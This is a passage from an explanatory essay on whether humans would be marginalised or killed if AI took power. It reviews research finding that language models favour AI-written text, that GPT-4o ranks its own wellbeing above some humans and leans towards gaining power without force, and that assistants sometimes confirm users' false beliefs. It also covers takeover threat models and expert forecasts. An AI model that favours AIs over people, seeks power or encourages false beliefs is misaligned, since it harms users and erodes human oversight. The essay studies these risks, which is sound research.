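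Poor land protected the animals and peoples living there only until somebody found a use for it. Law and affection lasted longer and worked best together. Affection alone preserved the horses that owners could afford to keep, and the 1971 law preserved wild horses that nobody owned. But that law has lasted because enough voters and politicians still care about wild horses, and the Black Hills treaty failed when too few cared about the Lakota.

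Five famous cases cannot establish this pattern. A proper test would include many species and peoples that left no survivors, and researchers would record the four factors without knowing the outcomes. They should also record what the newcomer wants from its neighbours, which Freitas-Groff's data on island birds suggest may matter as much as how capable it is. Each species of predatory mammal introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals did not raise it.

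### How AI differs from these precedents

Some differences favour humans. People design AIs, can test them and can decide not to build them, whereas horses had no part in designing the tractor. People also start out owning the property, running the courts and holding the vote. Colonised peoples had land and often treaties, but rarely had a say in the governments that broke those treaties. The United States did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, after they had lost most of their land. People today could use their political power before AIs gained much of their own.

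AIs have an advantage in speed, since companies can copy them quickly. Freitas-Groff estimates that if AIs changed the world as slowly as a new biological species, they would cause essentially no extinctions in their first 50 years. If the pace depended on computation instead, Freitas-Groff puts the chance at about 25 percent that within ten years AIs would match all the thinking humans had done up to the megafauna extinctions, and thinks they would almost certainly match it within 50 years.

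AIs also might not share human sympathies. Indigenous peoples won back rights through protest and lawsuits, but they needed judges and voters from the majority who could recognise an injustice. Gorillas and wild horses depended entirely on human concern. Developers can try to train AIs to have similar concern, but these precedents cannot show whether that would work, because none of the weaker parties had a chance to shape the character of the stronger one.

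## What experiments and usage data show about present AI systems

People already shape the character of AI systems, and researchers can test the results. Most tests so far involve *large language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some experiments measure whether these models favour AIs over people when they have to choose. Other studies record how much people already leave to AI, which is relevant to whether humans are gradually losing influence.

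### Whether models favour text written by AI

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested models as assistants that recommend things to buy or read. The team included Jan Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions. For the products, the models worked from a bare list of features, so that both descriptions covered the same item. Each model then had to recommend one item from each pair of human and model versions, without being told who had written the texts.

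Models might choose AI text because it is better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues gave 13 human research assistants the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and counted only the difference between the models' preferences and the humans' as evidence of bias.

| Writer of the AI version | Item | Humans chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
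| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. In a market like the one in the first row, products with AI-written descriptions would win 36 percent of sales if people made all the choices, and 62.5 percent if AI assistants made half of them.

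The human comparison is the weakest part of the study, because only six people judged each type of item and none were real customers. Another possible objection is that the human texts were poor. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer a critical letter in *Reply to Yu et al*, pointing out that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts.

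Many models also tend to choose whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove the problem completely. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Its overall rate of choosing AI text is then

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.58,

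which makes a strong preference look weak. The habit also suggests that many of these choices are shallow. In the median run for which the data record positions, the order of the texts decided about 40 percent of the items.

### Whether models favour their own text

If each model favoured only its own writing, rival AIs might partly cancel out one another's biases. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the experiment to find out. The analysis splits the rate at which model *j* chose text by model *i* into four parts:

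rate = average + appeal of writer *i* + leaning of chooser *j* + γ,

where γ applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model. Across all three types of item, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 10 points, but they can't rule out one of 2 or 3.

The reanalysis supported the main finding. Models share a preference for AI-written text, with no detectable preference for their own. Competition between AI companies would therefore do little to help a person whose writing all the models rated poorly. However, that person could ask any of the models to rewrite the text.

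This makes the bias easier to escape than discrimination against people for being human. Laurito and colleagues describe two possible futures. In the moderate one, people have to pay for AI writing help to be judged fairly, which would hurt those who can't afford it. In the more speculative one, independent AI agents keep the best writing models to themselves and gradually come to trade mainly with one another. Only the second would marginalise humans as a group. Hiring could be an early test, because applicants increasingly use language models to polish their résumés, as Xu, Li and Jiang note in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. The five models in the original experiment all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

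### How models trade human lives against AI interests

A model can prefer a style of writing without caring more about AIs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what models value. They had 23 models choose between many pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property".

They then looked for a set of scores, or *utilities*, that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model chooses x over y is

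P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50 percent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 percent as x pulls ahead. This formula explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also rarely went round in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest, this happened in less than 1 percent of sampled triples.

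To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people in a given group:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two groups have the same *a*, saving one person in the first group is worth as much as saving N people in the second when ln N equals the difference between their *b* values, divided by *a*. By this method, the exchange rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o is about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. When asked directly, it may answer that it doesn't prefer one nationality to another.

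The results on power are more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and whether it would gain that power by force. Models tended to favour outcomes that gave them power without force, and this tendency did not change with ability. More capable models generally rejected power gained by force more strongly, with some exceptions. If these answers reflected how AIs would act, they would be more reassuring about violent takeover than about marginalisation, since AIs could acquire most of the world's property and influence without force.

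### How stable the measured preferences are

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but varied the task in which the model made its choice. A model might have to make the same choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Earlier checks had mostly changed the wording or the order of the options.

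Across more than 1.2 million choices, models ranked different kinds of outcome in broadly the same order from one context to another, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1, leaving the direction of the preference the same, but it could reverse a weaker preference by turning 2 to 1 into 0.8 to 1. The choices that changed most included those about fairness between groups, the model's own preservation and trade-offs between harms, all of which matter for whether AIs would respect human interests.

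The logarithmic curve helps explain why exchange rates change so easily. Doubling the number of people saved raises U by only 0.69*a*, so a small change in a group's utility can correspond to a large change in the number of lives. The claim that GPT-4o ranks itself above a middle-class American therefore describes its answers to one kind of question, and may not describe how the model would choose in a different task.

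### Whether preferences predict behaviour

Even a stable preference would matter little for human safety if it never affected what a model did. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether preferences affect choices by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 percent of the time, whereas guessing among five paintings would do so 20 percent of the time. But the test recorded only what models said they would choose.

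Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first measured each model's preferences among religions, animal species, countries and policies. The resulting utilities predicted 94 percent of choices not used to calculate them, so the earlier finding of coherent preferences held up.

The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition and what a sponsor would fund if the model's work won. In one version the prize was an outcome the model had ranked highly, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, and in the other it was an outcome the model had ranked low. AI judges compared the two pieces of work without being told which prize each was written for.

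| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred prize against less preferred prize | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could detect the difference. The last row also shows that the models took some account of the prize, since they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, perhaps because developers had trained them not to help with such causes.

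Preferences may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An AI asked to divide money between groups might therefore act on a bias that had not affected how hard it worked. A model might also treat an imaginary sponsor as irrelevant. The experiment is good evidence that these models do not work harder to get what they say they prefer, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they controlled real resources.

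The result also makes models' answers in favour of human welfare less reassuring. If answers that put AIs ahead of people do not show how a model would act, the favourable answers do not show that it would protect people.

### Whether people are handing over their own judgement

Even if no AI favours other AIs, humans could lose influence by ceasing to make decisions themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic at the time. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

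This idea is narrower than humanity's loss of control over its future, and it differs from losing a skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered in this sense. Nor is a patient who follows a doctor's advice, as long as the advice serves what the patient wants.

A conversation rarely reveals a person's true values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. Confirming someone's delusion about a government plot would count as severe potential for false beliefs. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

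| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but if an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Some topics are much riskier than others. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the figure was less than 1 percent.

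Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, or about 1 in 5,600, people had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and some regretted it immediately.

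The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. They could also be lower, because even a small rate of classification errors can inflate the count of such a rare event. Claude's ratings were usually within one severity level of human ratings, but if it wrongly marked just 1 conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the reported severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

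### Why people might keep doing it

People in these situations asked Claude what to do, what to say and who was right, and mostly accepted the answers. Claude did not usually push them to do so, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. They hand over each decision because it seems helpful at the time, which resembles gradual disempowerment more than manipulation by a hostile AI.

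Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people appeared to have acted against their values, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, which suggests that many had not noticed a problem.

This matters because companies train assistants partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and scored them with the preference model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Training may therefore push assistants towards such answers less than users' ratings suggest, but this preference model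 would not have corrected the problem either.

The potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the trend. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't prove that people in general are becoming less independent.

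Most of these conversations concern private life, whereas marginalisation means losing influence over society. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those people work faster but let AI replace their own judgement, important work could reflect human values less, even though humans still officially do it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what happened in workplaces.

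### How much work AI companies still leave to people

AI companies are a good place to look for people delegating work to AI, because they have the newest systems and staff who know how to use them. They also intend to delegate more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim to build an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of growing dangers at the same time, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

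An automated researcher would have to complete whole projects, which is much harder than completing single tasks. Suppose a project needs five tasks in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, and nobody corrects any mistakes:

| Chance of completing each task | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

People may therefore seem indispensable for a long time and then quickly become much less necessary as agents get better at single tasks. Steady human involvement today doesn't guarantee that institutions will have many years to adjust.

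The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by autumn 2025 and three quarters by the time of the article, and that human developers review it. A person can direct or reject a change without typing any of it, so AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much control people have kept.

How much control these people have depends on whether they notice mistakes. Researchers writing for Brookings, a US think tank, had people screen résumés with racially biased AI models. The participants could not adequately identify the bias or keep it out of their decisions. Programmers may do better, because they can run code to see whether it works, whereas a recruiter may never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. Requiring a human to approve every decision could therefore preserve control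 in some jobs but only appear to preserve it in others.

### Employment and the labour share

Large-scale displacement of people by AI should reduce wages as a share of national income, but a decline in that share would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The US labour share was already falling before most of today's AI systems existed, and trade, older kinds of automation and the growing power of large firms could also contribute to any further decline.

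Usage data show more directly what AI does at work but contain less information about pay. Anthropic (2026) tracks how consumers and businesses use Claude, including whether it makes people faster and which tasks it supports best. About 38 percent of the December 2025 conversations concerned education and careers and 26 percent business and finance, with some counted under more than one topic. These figures show that people use AI for a wide range of economically important work, but not whether a worker who saves an hour takes on more work, earns more or loses the job.

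To separate these outcomes, researchers would need to follow the same firms and workers over time and compare those that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. They could look first at junior staff, since Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring them before dismissing anyone. A halt in hiring would show up in a firm's payroll years before it showed up in a country's labour share.

### From present systems to much stronger ones

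Whether humans would survive a takeover could depend on whether AIs had even a slight concern for them. The experiments provide little evidence about this, partly because they don't measure preferences at the relevant scale. GPT-4o's answers put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but they still gave human lives some value. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could reach. An AI could value itself a thousand times as much as a human and still be willing to give up that much. The "selfish" answers that worried many readers are therefore compatible with human survival, though they give less reason to expect that AIs would share control.

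A test that compares one life with ten gives no reason to expect the same pattern when the choice is between a planet and a galaxy, so no one can safely extend the fitted curves that far. The behaviour of present models also cannot show that they would refrain from taking everything from people, because they have never had the chance to do so.

Trends across models of different sizes are more informative because they show how preferences have changed as ability increased. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, more capable models had more similar preferences, possibly because developers train them on much of the same text. If this continued, powerful AIs from rival companies might all be somewhat kind to people, or all share the same flaw. People would then be less able to rely on rival AIs to restrain one another. But the trend comes from models that people could still switch off and retrain,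 and training methods may change greatly before any system could seize power.

The usage studies are similarly limited as evidence on whether people regain lost influence. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether someone who asked Claude to make every decision was making their own again a month later. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with people saying, for example, that they could not get through the day without the assistant. Anthropic suggests interviews, multi-session studies and randomised trials to learn more.

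In a simpler test, companies could switch off their AI agents for a few weeks and record which work their staff could still do, how much slower it was and whether anyone had forgotten how the systems worked. Repeating the test every year would show whether working without the agents was becoming harder.

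## What forecasters, researchers and the public expect

Tests of present AI systems cannot show what AIs would do if they had power over people, so estimates of extinction and marginalisation rely heavily on judgement. Most of the questions that forecasters, AI researchers and the public have answered were about extinction alone, or about extinction and disempowerment together. Few asked whether people might survive but lose control.

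In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with unusually good records of prediction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

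The groups disagreed less, in relative terms, about disasters short of extinction. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, gives the figures for all causes combined in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, experts gave 20 percent and superforecasters 9 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would survive a disaster. Karger cautions that nobody knows how best to get people to estimate such small probabilities.

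### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up from April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

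The study defined an *existential catastrophe* as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. During the study, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. These estimates exclude comfortable marginalisation, which would not meet the definition.

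The groups' estimates were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned 40 percent. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
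| AI causes extinction unintentionally by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Adding up the first three rows gives a rough total for the bad outcomes each group expected before 2100. Extinction made up about 44 percent of that total for the concerned group but less than 1 percent for the sceptics, who expected people to survive in nearly all the bad outcomes.

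The agreement over a thousand years is weaker than it appears. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40 percent, but their 70 percent for no bad outcome implies a total of 30 percent. Medians often don't add up, because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. Nobody will ever be able to score these forecasts. The last row also includes futures in which people live comfortably under AI rule, so it does not give the chance of coexistence.

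### When AI would become the main force

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants by what year, if any, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future. Displacement required AI's power over people to match or exceed the power that people held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which implies that they thought displacement was less than 50 percent likely ever to happen.

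This question separates control from survival better than the others, though a date alone could fit either marginalisation or extinction. Each group had only 11 people, so replacing one sceptic could have moved the sceptics' median date a long way. The answers were collected shortly after GPT-4's release and are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

The 405-year gap is surprising because both groups gave "powerful AI" about a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. The term meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Sceptics thought the remaining tasks might be important and hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and thought AI might run short of useful training data. Sceptics gave a 20 percent chance, and the concerned group 4 percent, that powerful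 AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of its cost or a collective human decision.

A late date for displacement helps explain how the sceptics could expect it and still doubt extinction, since their extinction forecasts stopped in 2100. If extinction by AI happens only after displacement, then

P(extinction by 2100) = P(displacement by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, given displacement).

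A forecast of 0.12 percent could mean a 1 percent chance of displacement and a 12 percent chance that displacement, if it happened, would kill everyone, or it could mean the reverse. Someone who held the first view would be fairly pessimistic about life under AI but expect it to come late.

Sceptics also doubted that powerful AIs would want everyone dead. One expected any vastly superintelligent AI to take power, but thought it would have partly human values because it would have learned from human data. Another asked why an AI would exterminate people, which takes effort and damages the planet, rather than subjugate them or cooperate on unequal terms. A third pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every one on Earth. Some expected rival AIs to restrain one another, or humans and AIs to merge gradually.

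Concerned participants replied that an AI willing to kill 60 percent of people would probably have no particular reason to spare the rest. Even on this question, the two groups' views may have been closer than their headline figures. One sceptic estimated a 15 percent chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, not far below Greenblatt's estimate of about 25 percent for extinction after a takeover.

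### Surveys that count extinction and disempowerment together

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked much larger numbers of AI researchers about the same dangers. An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts asked each of them one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It also asked all of them how good or bad it would be in the long run for AI to outperform humans at every task.

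| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing either | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing either within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

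The second question got higher answers than the first, though it should have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity or its power. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Answers to the third question suggest that researchers who expected a catastrophe mostly expected it within 100 years, since the mean for that period is almost 90 percent of the mean for all time.

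None of these versions separates extinction from disempowerment. Suppose one researcher gives extinction 1 percent and survival without control 9 percent, while a colleague reverses those figures. Both would answer 10 percent, although the first considers marginalisation more likely than extinction and the second considers it less likely. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts says it wanted to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people lived. It accepts that the answers do not show how much of the risk is literal extinction, and thinks the share may be low because some respondents wrote about other dangers. It also warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

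The tournament's figures can't reliably show how much of the combined risk is extinction. Its AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the survey's figure for the combined outcome within 100 years was 5 percent, which would make extinction three fifths of the risk. But the two estimates come from different people, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the 3 percent runs from 0.49 to 10 percent, so extinction could be anywhere from a tenth of the combined risk to all of it.

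For some researchers, the distinction between marginalisation and extinction hardly matters. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks humanity could be completely disempowered and go extinct, suddenly or step by step, and that this could be more likely than not. Someone who believes marginalisation leads to extinction can reasonably give a single probability for both, but a survey's median doesn't show how many respondents believed this.

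Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question, gave a median of about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend a talk on existential risk are an unusual group. Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took its survey, so their answers could be skewed too. However, the invitation did not mention risk, and the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of superhuman AI. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

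The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. In another study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave much lower numbers. AI Impacts doubts that this applies to its respondents, many of whom gave answers well above 5 percent. Even so, the survey is better evidence that many AI researchers take these outcomes seriously than of any particular percentage.

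### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent views from a panel regularly surveyed about AI. In April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

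The panel also forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Experts gave an 11 percent chance, and superforecasters an 8.5 percent chance, that it would reach the highest level on the scale, comparable to the rise of humans. Both groups expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

These answers concern AI's abilities and importance, and the published results include no question about whether people would survive or keep control. AI could matter as much as the rise of humans while people still directed it. Forecasters who expect AGI sooner do not necessarily expect displacement sooner. The sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI by 2100 and still put displacement centuries later. A useful follow-up would ask each forecaster for three probabilities that add up to 100 percent: that humans die out, that they survive without control, and that they survive with a real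 share of control.

Forecasts about AI's abilities can at least be checked against results. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with an 80 percent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Experts who underestimate the speed of progress may also expect displacement to come later than it will, though this would not affect their views on what AIs would do to people afterwards.

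The panel's results need careful reading because many questions ask for predictions of what panellists will say. The institute had to correct an earlier result, as readers noted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The original report gave 23 percent as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23 percent of panellists would say progress had been rapid. An expert could predict that while thinking rapid progress almost impossible, if they expected some colleagues to overstate it.

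### What the public expects

Americans have become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about it in June, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only 9 percent were more excited. Over the next 20 years, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 5 percent expected it to lead to more. In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

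Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in each, although many people choose a neutral answer when offered one. Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

That figure does not mean that 73 percent expect extinction, because people can be very concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration felt this way, and one of them called a 1 percent risk high. By contrast, Pew's question about jobs asked what people thought would happen. The polls show that most Americans expect AI to displace workers and that most worry about human survival, but not how likely they think extinction is or whether they expect to keep control.

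Experts are more optimistic than the public about how AI will affect human decision-making, a question related to control. In the institute's 2026 survey, 58 percent of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of the public. Another 39 percent of the public expected people to get worse at them.

### Whether evidence could settle the disagreement

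Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would bring the sceptics and the concerned closer together. One of the best candidates was that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance and would have become slightly less worried if it did not happen. Learning the answer would have removed only about 5 percent of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

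Some of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason about an unprecedented future. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory. Concerned participants started from the species that died out after humans arrived, though the strength of that precedent depends on which species are counted. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggests that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory. Another replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade skilled forecasters should count heavily against such an argument. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of extinction, but forecasters earn their reputations on short-term questions, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to predicting events a century away.

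*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break arguments about AI from Lex Fridman podcast interviews into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what current AI can do. LeCun expected personal AI assistants to protect people from hostile AIs, much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy thought controlling superintelligence for ever was as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result fits the adversarial collaboration, where arguments about AI's goals and the speed of progress also dominated.

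Values mattered more in the podcast's debates about AI companions. In one comparison, both speakers accepted that an artificial companion had reduced people's loneliness, but one doubted that relief from loneliness was what people seek in human relationships. Marginalisation could divide people similarly. Two forecasters might agree that AIs will keep humanity healthy, rich and powerless, yet disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe. Some participants in the adversarial collaboration said they would not necessarily regard displacement by AI as a bad outcome.

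## How marginalisation and extinction compare in welfare, agency and long-run value

People disagree about how bad comfortable marginalisation would be, partly because they hold different theories of what makes a life go well. The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes three in *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Preference theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and many include achievement.

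These theories mostly agree in practice today, because money, health and education tend to improve people's lives by all three standards. They could disagree sharply about a world where AIs can arrange people's lives, or even minds, in almost any way.

### Comfortable, neglected and manipulated lives

| Survivors' lives | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | Knowledge, friendship, achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
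| Comfortable | High | High, except for desires to influence the world | Mostly available, but fewer achievements that matter to others |
| Neglected | Low | Low | Low, though friendship may survive |
| Manipulated | Possibly the highest | High only if desires that AIs created count | Low, because many beliefs are false |

If AIs ran the economy and the government, a family might still have excellent food and medicine, plenty of friends and no need to work. A hedonist could rate their lives above almost any life today. A preference theorist might agree, but would add that some people want their country to govern itself or their grandchildren to help shape the world, and marginalisation would frustrate those desires however pleasant daily life became. People born later might never want such things, and a preference theorist would then count them as better off than their grandparents, even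 though they had no more influence.

Marginalised humans could still achieve some things they value. Millions of people play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Learning the violin or raising a child could also remain worthwhile even if AIs were more capable. But a biologist who hoped to cure a disease would lose something if an AI could do it in an afternoon, because the biologist wanted the work to help patients as well as solve a puzzle.

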